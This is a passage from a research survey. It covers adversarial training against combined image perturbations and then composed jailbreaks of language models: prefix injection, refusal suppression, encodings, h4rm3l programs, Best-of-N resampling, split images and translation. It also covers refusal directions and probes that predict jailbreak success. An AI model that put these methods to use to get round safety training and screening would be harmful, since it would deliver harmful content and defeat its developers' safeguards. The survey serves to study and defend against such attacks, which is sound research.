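Here v_p is the step of a given size in that norm that raises the loss fastest, and P_p moves the result to the nearest perturbation that the norm's budget permits. An l-infinity step changes every pixel by the same amount, while an l1 step concentrates on a few. The method keeps the candidate with the highest loss as the new δ and repeats, 50 times on CIFAR-10. A search can start with faint noise everywhere and end with large changes to a few pixels, which a search confined to one norm cannot do. The final perturbation still fits within the budget of at least one norm, so the method improves the search of the union without combining perturbation types.

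Multi steepest descent reached a union accuracy of 47.0% on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity, l2 and l1 noise, compared with 40.6% for "avg" and 34.9% for "max". On MNIST it reached 58.4%, compared with 34.9% for "avg" and 42.1% for "max". Which of the two older strategies did better depended on the dataset, and both were hard to tune. On MNIST, "max" exceeded 40% in only a tenth of the training configurations that Maini, Wong and Kolter tried, while multi steepest descent exceeded 50% in about 40% of them. Multi steepest descent also produced fewer thresholding filters, which is consistent with the gradient masking explanation.

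Little of the trade-off remains in the CIFAR-10 result. The l-infinity specialist kept 50.7% accuracy against l-infinity noise alone, only 3.7 points more than the new classifier kept against all three noises. The new classifier even beat the l2 specialist against l2 noise, by 64.3% to 61.6%, so the specialists are useful for comparison but don't set a true upper limit. On unmodified images, the new classifier was less accurate, at 81.1%, compared with 83.3% for the l-infinity specialist and 90.2% for the l2 specialist. A clear gap remained on MNIST, where the weakest specialist kept 69.2% accuracy against its own noise.

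### A cheaper route

All of these strategies take a lot of computation, because each added perturbation type means more attacks to compute. Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, timed several methods on the same graphics processor. Ordinary adversarial training against l-infinity noise took 177 minutes on CIFAR-10 and gave a union accuracy of 15.7%. Multi steepest descent took 1,693 minutes and reached 47.0%. Cutting its search from 50 steps to 10 reduced the time to 342 minutes and the accuracy to 33.3%.

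SNAP (shaped noise augmented processing) trains against l-infinity perturbations only, but adds random noise to every image before the network processes it. The total strength of the noise is fixed, but every ten passes through the data, the method redistributes it to give more to the pixels that l2 attacks change most. At test time, the classifier averages its outputs over several random draws of the noise.

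In an ordinary network, the most damaging l-infinity and l1 perturbations spread over nearly all of the roughly 3,000 directions in which a CIFAR-10 image can change. After training against l-infinity perturbations, the damaging perturbations of all three types fell mostly within the same 250 directions. This overlap suggests that adding random noise to l-infinity training may be enough to protect against the other two types. Laplace noise worked best, probably because it contains more extreme values than Gaussian noise of the same strength and so resembles an l1 attack.

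Adding SNAP to TRADES, a training method that balances accuracy on clean and attacked images, raised union accuracy from 21.4% to 40.8% and training time from 258 to 280 minutes. The overhead was about 10% for the slower methods, as Patil and colleagues reported, but the same 22 minutes increased the fastest method's training time by almost half. Random noise can mask gradients, so Patil and colleagues averaged the gradient over eight draws of the noise in their attacks.

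The reduced computation made it possible to report union accuracy on full-size ImageNet for the first time. SNAP raised union accuracy on ImageNet from 12.6% to 32.4% and accuracy on unmodified images from 61.7% to 66.8%. However, the method is designed for added noise, and Patil and colleagues leave rotations and texture changes to future work.

### Mixtures of two types

Tramèr and Boneh also tested their "max" classifiers with affine attacks, in which two types of perturbation share one budget. To combine noise with rotation, they drew random rotations and shifts within a fraction β of the usual limits, added l-infinity noise within a fraction 1 − β of its usual budget, and kept the result that was worst for the classifier. To combine l-infinity and l1 noise, they updated the two perturbations in turn.

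On MNIST, accuracy fell from 83.8% under the union of noise and rotation to 62.6% under their mixture. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing two noises had a smaller effect on CIFAR-10, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh's theorems for linear classifiers predict roughly this pattern. Their experiments left out mixtures of noises on MNIST, where gradient masking would have made the numbers hard to interpret.

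None of these classifiers was trained on mixtures. The results therefore show that protection against the union does not fully carry over to mixtures, but leave open whether training on them would help.

### Composite attacks

Hsiung and colleagues studied that question in 2022 with a stronger attacker. Their composite adversarial attack applies up to six changes in sequence: hue, saturation, rotation, brightness, contrast and l-infinity noise. Each change has its own full range instead of a share of a common budget. Hue can move anywhere on the colour wheel, rotation can reach 10 degrees either way, and saturation and contrast can vary by 30%.

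Six changes can come in 720 orders, and an attacker can't follow a gradient from one order to the next. The attack gets round this by blending. It keeps a table of weights z_ij, the share of change j at step i, with every row and column adding up to 1. Each step then produces a weighted mixture of all the changed images:

x_i = z_i1 · A₁(x_{i−1}) + … + z_in · A_n(x_{i−1})

The loss on the final blend has a gradient with respect to the weights, so the attack increases the weights that raise the loss, then rescales the table so that each row and column adds up to 1 again. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for matching items to places, then turns the table into a definite order. For each order, the attack searches for the most damaging strength of each change in turn.

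The order of the perturbations mattered most for classifiers not trained on compositions. Against an ImageNet classifier trained on l-infinity noise, changing the contrast and then adding noise caused errors on 58.2% of the images the classifier had originally got right, compared with 48.8% when the noise was added first. This is probably because noise added last is fitted to the image the classifier receives, whereas changing the contrast afterwards distorts the noise.

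The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet for an ordinary classifier, for one trained on l-infinity noise, and for one trained on composite attacks.

| Training | No attack | Hue alone | Five changes without noise | Noise alone | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 50.9% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l-infinity noise | 62.4% | 38.1% | 9.0% | 33.5% | 2.8% |
| Composite attacks | 60.0% | 51.0% | 38.9% | 25.2% | 11.8% |

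Accuracy falls steeply between one change and six, but the sixth change, l-infinity noise, is enough by itself to reduce the ordinary classifier's accuracy to zero. The classifier trained on composite attacks has 25.2% accuracy under noise alone and 11.8% when the other five changes are added, which is a case of synergy.

It is unclear whether the composition also beats the union, in which an attacker tries the noise and the other five changes separately. If the two attacks succeeded independently of each other, the classifier would still label about 16% of images correctly under the union. The figure could be from 4% to 25%, depending on how many images are misclassified under both attacks.

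The middle column is better evidence of a conflict between attack types. When the attacker changed only colours, contrast, brightness and angle, the classifier trained on l-infinity noise had less than half the accuracy of the ordinary one. The same happened on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary classifier kept 44.2% accuracy under these changes and the noise-trained one kept 21.3%.

### Generalized adversarial training

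To defend against such attacks, Hsiung and colleagues used the composite attack as the inner search of adversarial training, a procedure they call generalized adversarial training. They started from a classifier already trained on l-infinity noise because training from scratch was unstable. They then applied all six changes to every training image, even if the classifier already misclassified it after the first two or three.

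On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy from 3.7% to 21.8% under the full six-part attack, and from 21.3% to 66.6% under the five changes without noise. But it lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 82.1% on unmodified images, and from 53.5% to 46.6% under l-infinity noise alone. An ordinary classifier of the same design scored 95.2% on unmodified images, so most of the total loss in clean accuracy came from the earlier training on noise.

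The search for harmful combinations was essential to the method. Hsiung and colleagues also tried adversarial training on images they had already recoloured and rotated at random strengths. With a second network design, the best version of this kept 9.8% accuracy under the full attack, compared with 21.9% for generalized adversarial training. Learning the order of the changes during training had a smaller effect. With the first design, it raised accuracy from the 18.8% achieved with a random order to 21.8%, but increased training time on eight graphics processors from 16 to 28 hours.

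Even after this training, the classifier gets almost four out of five images wrong under the full attack. The true figure may be worse, because robust accuracy measured with an imperfect search is an upper limit. The attack optimises the strength of one change at a time. When Hsiung and colleagues optimised all the strengths together, which in principle should find attacks at least as good, the success rate against the noise-trained classifier fell from 95.8% to 72.0%, evidently because the joint search was too hard to do well.

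### Rankings that disagree

Researchers usually compare robust classifiers on RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, a suite of four strong attacks that each stay within one norm. In *CARBEN*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) set up a second ranking that adds composite attacks. They reranked the ten best CIFAR-10 classifiers on RobustBench's list for l-infinity noise under these attacks. The rank correlation with AutoAttack was 0.16 when the attacks combined five image changes other than noise, and 0.38 when they also included noise.

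Ten classifiers are too few to distinguish either number from zero or from a moderate correlation. A sample limited to the top of a ranking also tends to show weak correlations, because its members have similar scores. The individual entries are more informative. One classifier, trained with 100 million additional synthetic images, kept 66.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and 4.9% under the full composite attack. Another, trained with generalized adversarial training, kept 41.9% and 21.7%. This second classifier had trained on the same attack that the new ranking uses, so its lead there is weak evidence of robustness to other combinations.

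### Perturbations that nobody trained on

A developer cannot train on an attack type that nobody has thought of yet. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) therefore built ImageNet-UA, which tests classifiers on attacks not used in their training, including four new types. The defences they tested provided little robustness to these attacks, and the usual tests with l-infinity noise gave only a narrow picture of robustness.

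One response is to train on a broader set of changes in the hope that it includes the unknown ones. Perceptual adversarial training, by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, allows any change that is small by a neural network's measure of visual similarity. In the comparison by Patil and colleagues, it reached a union accuracy of 36.6% on CIFAR-10 against the three noises, well above the result of training on l-infinity noise alone. But the two versions that Hsiung and colleagues tested kept only 2.5% accuracy under the full composite attack, slightly less than the noise-trained classifier. A large shift in hue is probably not small by that measure, even though a person still recognises the object.

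### Developments from 2024 to 2026

Classifiers trained on a single norm are still vulnerable to others. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, evaluated ten RobustBench models under several norms. Their robust accuracy was 12.3 points lower when averaged over the norms than under l-infinity noise alone, and 23.5 points lower in the worst case. Classifiers trained on l-infinity noise were weakest against l1 noise, as they had been in 2019.

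Training on many perturbation types now takes much less computation. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, used 21 attack types, including three noises, fog, snow and blur. They first trained a CIFAR-10 classifier, already trained on l-infinity noise, on one type after another for three passes each, and recorded how its accuracy under the other types changed. Further training on noise improved accuracy under most of the non-noise attacks, but training on most of those attacks reduced robustness to noise. Summed over all pairs of types, the changes were a net loss of accuracy.

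This seems to conflict with the finding that noise training weakens a classifier against colour changes, but the attacks differ. Shifting hue or brightness applies a single setting to the whole image, whereas many of the 21 types alter fine detail, as pixel noise does.

Wang and colleagues alternate frequently between perturbation types so that the classifier never drifts far towards one of them. At each training step, their method picks a single type, favouring those where training has recently improved robustness to that type and to others, with a bonus for types it has rarely used. On CIFAR-10, average robust accuracy rose from 33.5% to 51.8%, and accuracy on unmodified images from 82.9% to 85.3%.

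The choice of attack type hardly mattered. Picking types at random gave 51.4% average accuracy, and "avg" training on all 21 types at every step gave 51.5% but took about 13 hours instead of 40 minutes. All of these figures are averages over attack types, not union accuracies. *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" for the average of accuracy under two norms, so the term's meaning needs checking in each paper.

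Results for the union in the strict sense are improving slowly. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, avoid forcing all the protection into one set of parameters. They train one network against l1 noise and another against l-infinity noise, with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, and connect them by a curve:

φ(t) = (1 − t)² θ₁ + 2t(1 − t) ω + t² θ₂

Each value of t between 0 and 1 gives a network on the curve, and training adjusts ω so that all of these networks resist all three noises. Networks near each end do best against that end's noise, while resistance to l2 noise peaks in between. Zhang and Wang take several of these networks as "experts" and add a router that picks one expert for each input at the most sensitive layers. An attacker can then try to exploit the router by steering an image to the expert that is weakest against the noise in use, so Zhang and Wang leave out any network that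 does badly against one of the norms, even if it is excellent against another.

Zhang and Wang's method improved union accuracy over the strongest earlier method by 2.37 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 points on ImageNet-100, two datasets with 100 classes each. They still compared their method with multi steepest descent, among others, though it was seven years old by then, and they also used it to train the curve.

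## 2023 and 2024: the first combined jailbreaks of language models

Jailbreak researchers first combined techniques as a way to attack models, whereas vision researchers had approached combined attacks mainly as a problem for training. In 2023, Wei and colleagues applied several transformations to the same harmful request and compared the result with that of each transformation alone. They chose which transformations to combine based on a theory about why safety training fails.

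### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

During pretraining, a chat model learns to predict text from a very large collection. It then learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to two problems with this process.

Wei and colleagues call the first "competing objectives". Training rewards a model for following harmless instructions, writing probable text and refusing harmful requests. An attacker can make these aims conflict by adding innocent-looking instructions about the form of the answer that leave little room for a refusal. Prefix injection dictates how the answer begins, and refusal suppression rules out the usual wording of refusals. Prefix injection succeeded on 22% of requests to GPT-4, and refusal suppression on 25%. The rate for prefix injection fell to 6% when Wei and colleagues replaced the dictated opening with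 a neutral greeting, and the rate for refusal suppression fell to zero when they reversed the rules on wording. The content of the instructions therefore mattered, not just the presence of extra text.

The second problem, mismatched generalization, arises because pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may learn to read an encoding during pretraining without ever seeing a refusal written in it. It can then understand an encoded request and answer it as if it had no safety training. This failure requires a model capable enough to read the encoding. Under one standard encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear responses to 91% of requests, mostly because it couldn't read them, while the larger GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34%.

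Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not solve either problem. The first comes from the training objective, which stays the same as models grow, and the second may get worse as models learn to understand more kinds of disguised requests. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a filter can't flag a message it is unable to decode.

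### The combination attacks of 2023

The main test used 32 harmful requests, taken or adapted from the developers' safety testing of GPT-4 and Claude. Wei and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero and labelled every response by hand. Their first combination combined prefix injection and refusal suppression with an encoding, so it exploited both failure modes. The second added a constraint on style, and the third added further constraints on content and format.

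| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| Encoding | 34% | 38% |
| First combination (these three) | 56% | 66% |
| Second combination | 69% | 84% |
| Third combination | 94% | 81% |
| Union of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

The first combination succeeded on more requests than its best component on both models, which is synergy. On Claude, it also beat the union of its three components. They succeeded on 0, 5 and 12 of the 32 requests, so their union was at most 17, while the combination succeeded on 21. It therefore succeeded on at least four requests where every component had failed. On GPT-4, the union could have been as high as 26, so it is unclear whether the combination, which succeeded on 18, beat it.

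The encoding attack was itself a combination, because it encoded both the request and the answer. On GPT-4, encoding only the request succeeded for three requests, encoding only the answer succeeded for two, and encoding both succeeded for eleven.

Adding more ingredients did not always help. The third combination did much better than the second on GPT-4 but succeeded on one fewer request on Claude. Wei and colleagues repeated the test on 317 requests they had not seen while designing the attacks. On GPT-4, the second combination succeeded on 86% of these and the third on 93%. On Claude, the second succeeded on 89% and the third on 87%, so the high rates on both models were not specific to the original 32 requests.

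In this larger test, the two combinations failed on 11% and 13% of requests to Claude, but at least one succeeded on 99%. Although they shared most of their components, they failed on largely different requests. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about 1.4% of requests, close to the observed 1%.

Claude was also an early example of a model whose protection against one kind of attack did not transfer to others. Anthropic appears to have trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack failed against it, including one that succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4. Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play framing. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one other attack succeeded. Wei and colleagues concluded that training against particular attacks was not enough, and suggested that combinations might be the hardest to defend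 against because there are so many.

### h4rm3l: jailbreaks as programs

Wei and colleagues had combined attacks by hand. In *H4RM3L*, Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024) automated this step with h4rm3l, a small programming language in which each jailbreak is a program. The building blocks, called primitives, are functions that take a text and return a changed text. One might encode the text, another translate it, and another place it in a role-play. A program applies several primitives in order, so every composition has an exact written form that other researchers can reproduce and a computer can search for.

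In each round of the search, a language model received 15 example programs and generated 20 new ones. The system tried each new program on five harmful requests and added those with above-average success to the pool of examples. The best version of the search increasingly favoured successful examples as the rounds went on. It found twenty attacks on GPT-4o with an average success rate above 80% in fewer than ten rounds. A version with only two general-purpose primitives was still below 70% after 80 rounds, so the search relied heavily on components people had already designed.

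In 10,460 attacks against six models, Doumbouya and colleagues found that success generally rose with the number of primitives in a program. They took this as support for the idea that combining attacks strengthens them. The evidence is weaker than the number of attacks suggests, because the programs came from a search that kept building on earlier successes. If programs also grew longer over time, the longer ones would do better partly because they came from later rounds. Isolating the effect of length would require adding or removing primitives while keeping the rest of the program fixed.

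The success rates during the search were also rough, since each came from only five requests. The published collection includes 2,656 attacks with an estimated rate of at least 40%, or two of five requests, but an attack with a true rate of 10% would reach that threshold about 8% of the time. The final tests used 50 requests and are more reliable. The best attack on GPT-4o succeeded on 94% of them, 50 percentage points more than the best previously published attack that Doumbouya and colleagues tried. The best attacks on Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B succeeded on 90% and 74%. The rates for Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet were 82% and 44%, but these are not comparable with the rest because Anthropic had noticed the stream of harmful output from the experiments and added extra filters to the researchers' account.

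The automated judge was imperfect as well. In a sample that people had labelled, 28% of the responses it called harmful were not.

Attacks tuned to one model seldom worked as well on another. The ten best attacks on Llama 3 70B did not transfer even to Llama 3 8B, from the same developer. A fixed list of strong compositions may therefore be a poor test of a model on which nobody has searched for attacks.

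### Random string compositions

Huang composed encodings without searching for the best ones. Huang's library has 20 transformations, including ciphers, reversals and changes of format. Each is invertible, meaning that a program can undo it exactly or almost exactly. A sequence of invertible steps is also invertible, so a program can encode the request and decode the answer automatically, however many steps there are.

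Huang first tried each transformation alone on 320 harmful requests. Many had low success rates, but on every model the union of all 20 succeeded on many more requests than any single one. Huang then drew 25 random compositions for each request and counted the attack as successful if at least one obtained a harmful answer. The success rates were 83.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 87.5% for Claude 3 Haiku, 91.2% for Claude 3 Opus, and 88.1% for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

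Despite these figures, composition does not seem to make encodings much stronger. Trying all 20 single transformations on each request, and counting a success if any of them worked, did about as well as trying 25 random compositions. Huang concluded that a random composition is, on average, about as effective as a single transformation. With only one random composition per request, the success rate was low.

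Repeated attempts can produce a high overall success rate even when each one is unlikely to succeed. If all requests were equally difficult and attempts were independent, a 7% chance of success per attempt would give 83.8% after 25 attempts, and a 9.3% chance would give 91.2%. Requests vary in difficulty, so the true average per attempt must be somewhat higher.

Composition gave the attacker many more distinct attempts. Huang ran the models with their randomness set to zero, so resending a prompt would have produced essentially the same answer. Twenty transformations used one at a time allow only 20 distinct attempts, while sequences of two or three allow thousands.

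Some of the successes may also be errors by Huang's automated judge, and the chance of at least one such error rises with the number of attempts. That chance is almost as high over the 20 single encodings as over the 25 attempts, so these errors cast more doubt on the absolute success rates than on the comparison between the two.

### More attempts and stronger attempts

Composition can raise an attacker's chance of at least one success by increasing K, the number of different attempts available, or p, the probability that each attempt succeeds. Huang's results are an example of increasing K. The combinations of Wei and colleagues increased p, because they succeeded more often than their components with a single attempt per request. The best h4rm3l programs also increased p, although finding them took thousands of attempts.

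*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that makes small random changes to the characters of a request and tries again until the model gives a harmful answer. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time. Trying up to 100 altered versions succeeded for 41% of requests, and trying up to 10,000 succeeded for 78%. People reviewed every response that the automated judge flagged, which makes false successes less likely.

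Repetition explains only part of the attack's success. With 500 attempts per request, altering the prompt produced success rates 3.5 to 22 times those of repeating the plain request. But when Hughes and colleagues resent the successful prompts, they obtained a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. They attribute the attack's success to the variety of its changes rather than to any particular one.

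Variety can help an attacker even when the average attempt is no more likely to succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues raised the randomness of two Llama 2 models and found that the average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% at all but the highest settings, while the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose. Under low randomness, many requests had almost no chance of success however often they were repeated. More randomness gave some of these requests a small chance per attempt, which became much larger over 49 attempts.

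Repeated attempts must also differ from one another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Depth, Not Breadth* that trying a fixed prompt a hundred times on a model without randomness only repeated the same attempt.

Hughes and colleagues then combined their random changes with a second attack, which fills the prompt with many example dialogues. The combination cut the number of attempts needed to succeed on 74% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274. If all requests were equally difficult, this would mean that p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, rose from about 0.02% to 0.5%.

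The difference matters for defence because a developer can limit or monitor an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts, as Anthropic did with the h4rm3l experiments, but has much less warning of an attack that usually works the first time. To tell which kind of attack a composition is, researchers have to compare it with its components at the same number of attempts. Early work mostly used composition to reach more requests, as Bugnot and colleagues point out, and systematic tests of which pairs strengthen each other came only in 2026.

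### Encodings against the models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models have superseded all of those tested in 2023 and 2024, and the strongest of them resist simple encodings much better. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) applied six fixed transformations from h4rm3l, including encodings, ciphers and role-play, to 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models called the answer harmful. Of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 (0.17%) succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 17 (0.04%) against its Fable 5. The union success rate, which is the share of requests on which at least one transformation succeeded, was therefore at most 1.0% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5.

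Rewriting each request once to be more persuasive, without feedback from the target model, succeeded on 3.0% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.42% of those to Fable 5. Both rates are more than ten times the per-attempt rates of the fixed transformations. An attacking model that kept revising its prompts in response to the target's answers reached 8.5% and 5.0%. These results show that the old components have lost most of their effectiveness when used alone. Franco did not test searched or random compositions, so it remains unknown what a new h4rm3l search would find.

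Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*, separated the effect of notation from that of rewording. Three fixed rules that put requests into mathematical notation had an average success rate of 11.0% on four models from 2024 and 2025, compared with 8.0% for plain requests. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the notation reduced success from 10.7% to at most 3.1%. When a second language model instead rewrote each request as a real mathematical problem, the average success rate was 46.3% across eight models. GPT-5 was more resistant, at 13% to 32% depending on the kind of mathematics, while Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate in the test, 67% on one kind.

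Results for small models with downloadable weights are harder to interpret. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026), disguised text drew harmful or partly harmful responses 62.3% of the time across seven such models, more than any other attack type, but the judge rated only 7.1% of the responses fully harmful. A preliminary human check found much lower rates of harm than the judge did. Some small models still cannot decode disguised text. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), none of the open models covered could decode a simple letter-substitution cipher, and Llama 3.1 8B could not decode the standard encoding that GPT-4 had decoded in 2023.

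Stronger models are losing this accidental protection, as Wei and colleagues predicted. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to harmless biology questions and measured how much accuracy the models lost. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy across the jailbreaks, while the more capable Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost only 7.7%. Complex ciphers reduced the weaker models' accuracy most, and Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not. Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past the separate classifiers that screen Anthropic's deployed models. The strongest models can usually understand encoded requests, so their resistance to these attacks depends increasingly on safety training and screening.

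## 2024 to 2026: whether different jailbreaks exploit one weakness or many

In the setting of the 2019 vision theorems, no classifier could resist both attacks because each attack destroyed the features that survived the other. Whether language models face a similar conflict depends on whether different jailbreaks exploit the same weakness inside the model. If every jailbreak works by hiding harm from one internal check, repairing that check could stop them all, alone or combined. But if encodings, role-play and persuasion exploit different weaknesses, each may need its own repair, and the repairs may interfere with one another.

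Researchers examine a model's activations to find out whether different jailbreaks exploit one weakness or many. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Researchers treat each activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a concept often corresponds to a direction. The further a point lies in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Researchers can also steer the model, which means shifting its activations along a direction while it runs, to see whether its behaviour changes.

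### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and compared the averages:

r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction, r, at every layer and at each token position after the instruction, then kept the version that best controlled refusal on other prompts. Removing this direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a request for the health benefits of yoga. The researchers also found that adversarial suffixes, strings of apparent gibberish chosen by computer search and added to a request, suppress the refusal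 direction.

A single direction did not fully explain refusal. With that direction permanently removed from Llama 2 7B, harmful requests succeeded 79.9% of the time without the model's default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) but only 22.6% with it. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability. The directions differed, but steering along them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The paper attributes this to a shared core with additional parts for each category.

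Jailbreaks could have different causes even if refusals share a common core. Every successful jailbreak ends without a refusal, so the refusal signal is likely to be weak whatever caused the jailbreak to succeed.

### Jailbreak vectors

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared the jailbreaks themselves. They started with 25 attack types and 352 harmful requests on four open models. For each type that worked well, they computed a jailbreak vector:

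v_j = average of (activation with jailbreak j − activation without it)

The vectors for different jailbreak types were fairly similar, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Ball and colleagues then took 20 successful examples of each type and subtracted one vector at a time from the model's activations as it answered. Averaged over all the types, subtracting any one of these vectors left at most 14% of the jailbreaks working, whereas subtracting a random vector of the same size left 57% to 71%. A vector from one type therefore stopped most jailbreaks of other types, including adversarial suffixes. This held across both failure modes that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described in 2023.

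But the vectors could transfer even if the jailbreaks had different causes. A successful jailbreak moves activations away from refusal, so subtracting its vector moves them back. A strong enough push towards refusal stops any jailbreak, just as it made the model refuse the question about yoga. Ball and colleagues also left out the standard encodings, the attack type that seems most likely to work differently from the others.

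*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studies the prefill jailbreak, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. Restoring the full activations brought back refusal in 100% of cases, but so did a control that used activations from harmless prompts, so the effect came from disrupting the model, not from restoring its recognition of harm. Restoring only the harm direction had a smaller effect, raising refusal by 34 and 17 percentage points more than a random direction did.

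### Probes across attack types

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, concluded that different jailbreaks use different mechanisms. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and tested five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. (The paper gives the total as 10,800 attempts, although 35 × 300 is 10,500.) They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from a model's activations at the last token of the prompt whether a jailbreak would succeed. Some were linear and others were small neural networks.

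On new prompts from familiar attack methods, the probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted methods fell to roughly 40% to 65% for four of the models, compared with 50% for guessing. It stayed at about 75% for Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety training.

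There are two reasons to doubt that this shows separate mechanisms. First, attack methods differ greatly in how often they succeed. On Ministral, one method succeeded on more than 90% of requests, while the median method succeeded on 26%. A probe could therefore predict well by identifying the method and using its usual success rate, without detecting why any jailbreak works. Identifying the method is easy, since Ball and colleagues found that activations cluster by jailbreak type. Such a probe would be useless on an unfamiliar method even if all jailbreaks worked the same way.

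The other reason is the baseline, meaning the accuracy a probe would get by always predicting failure. Each test of a left-out method used 300 prompts, and on Llama 3.2 3B even the best method succeeded only 14% of the time. Unless the researchers rebalanced these test sets, at most 42 prompts in each were successes, so the baseline was at least 86%. The probes had trained on equal numbers of successes and failures, so they may have predicted success too often on the new methods even when they had found a relevant feature.

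Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to steer the models. Without steering, the models complied with 21.0% of 100 plain harmful requests. Steering with the best type of probe reduced this to 4.8% in one direction and raised it to 41.0% in the other, so the probes had found something that affects behaviour. Because the requests were not disguised, the experiment does not show whether steering would stop an unfamiliar jailbreak. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features may exist that their probes could not capture.

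A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts the label, but not that the model uses this information or that the information concerns harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and got over 98% accuracy on familiar datasets. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B fell from 99.4% to 0.4% on a different collection of harmful requests.

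Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful content of requests but keeping the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. Accuracy recovered to 83% to 100% after a language model rephrased them, so the probes had relied largely on phrasing. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found a related problem. Its best probe scored 0.933 at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but also scored 0.792 at separating two collections of harmless text.

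Some detectors that use activations do have a trade-off like the one in vision. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 12 jailbreak families. Several score a prompt by comparing it with reference examples, and changing the examples to improve detection of one family could reduce detection of others. The researchers reset the threshold each time to keep the same target rate of false alarms. The trade-off arises because all the families share one score and one limit on false alarms. It need not apply to a model's own refusals, which can depend on many signals.

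### The same request in another form

In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) kept the meaning of a request fixed and changed only its form. They call safety training structurally general if a safe response to one version of a request guarantees a safe response to every equivalent version. Versions are equivalent if they have the same meaning and are equally harmful, so a translation qualifies, but a jailbreak that adds new instructions may not.

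Researchers sent 4,136 harmful instructions to several models, either in a single message or over several turns of a conversation. The average success rates were close, at 21.0% for single messages and 24.1% for conversations, but the two forms often succeeded on different requests. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only over several turns, 8.3% worked only in a single message, and the other half worked in both forms.

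A separate set of 500 instructions was given to the models as plain text, as one image of text, or as several images that each held part of the text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 1% of the plain text versions, none of the single images and 25% of the split images. Gemini 1.5 Flash was most vulnerable to single images, giving harmful answers to 72% of them and 30% of the split images. Translation also affected models differently. Translating text requests into Welsh raised GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers from 10% to 24%, but neither Gemini 1.5 model gave any harmful answers in Welsh or Tamil. These rates count any degree of compliance, so a stricter standard would produce lower ones.

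Protection failed to carry over between equivalent forms, but this could happen whether the model has one internal check that works only on familiar text or several separate checks. Broomfield and colleagues tested a defence that gives better evidence on this question. The model first rewrites the input as a plain English instruction. If it refuses the rewritten version, the system returns that refusal. Otherwise, the model answers the original input. On GPT-4o, this reduced the success rate of the two strongest image attacks from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless inputs rose from 13% to 17%.

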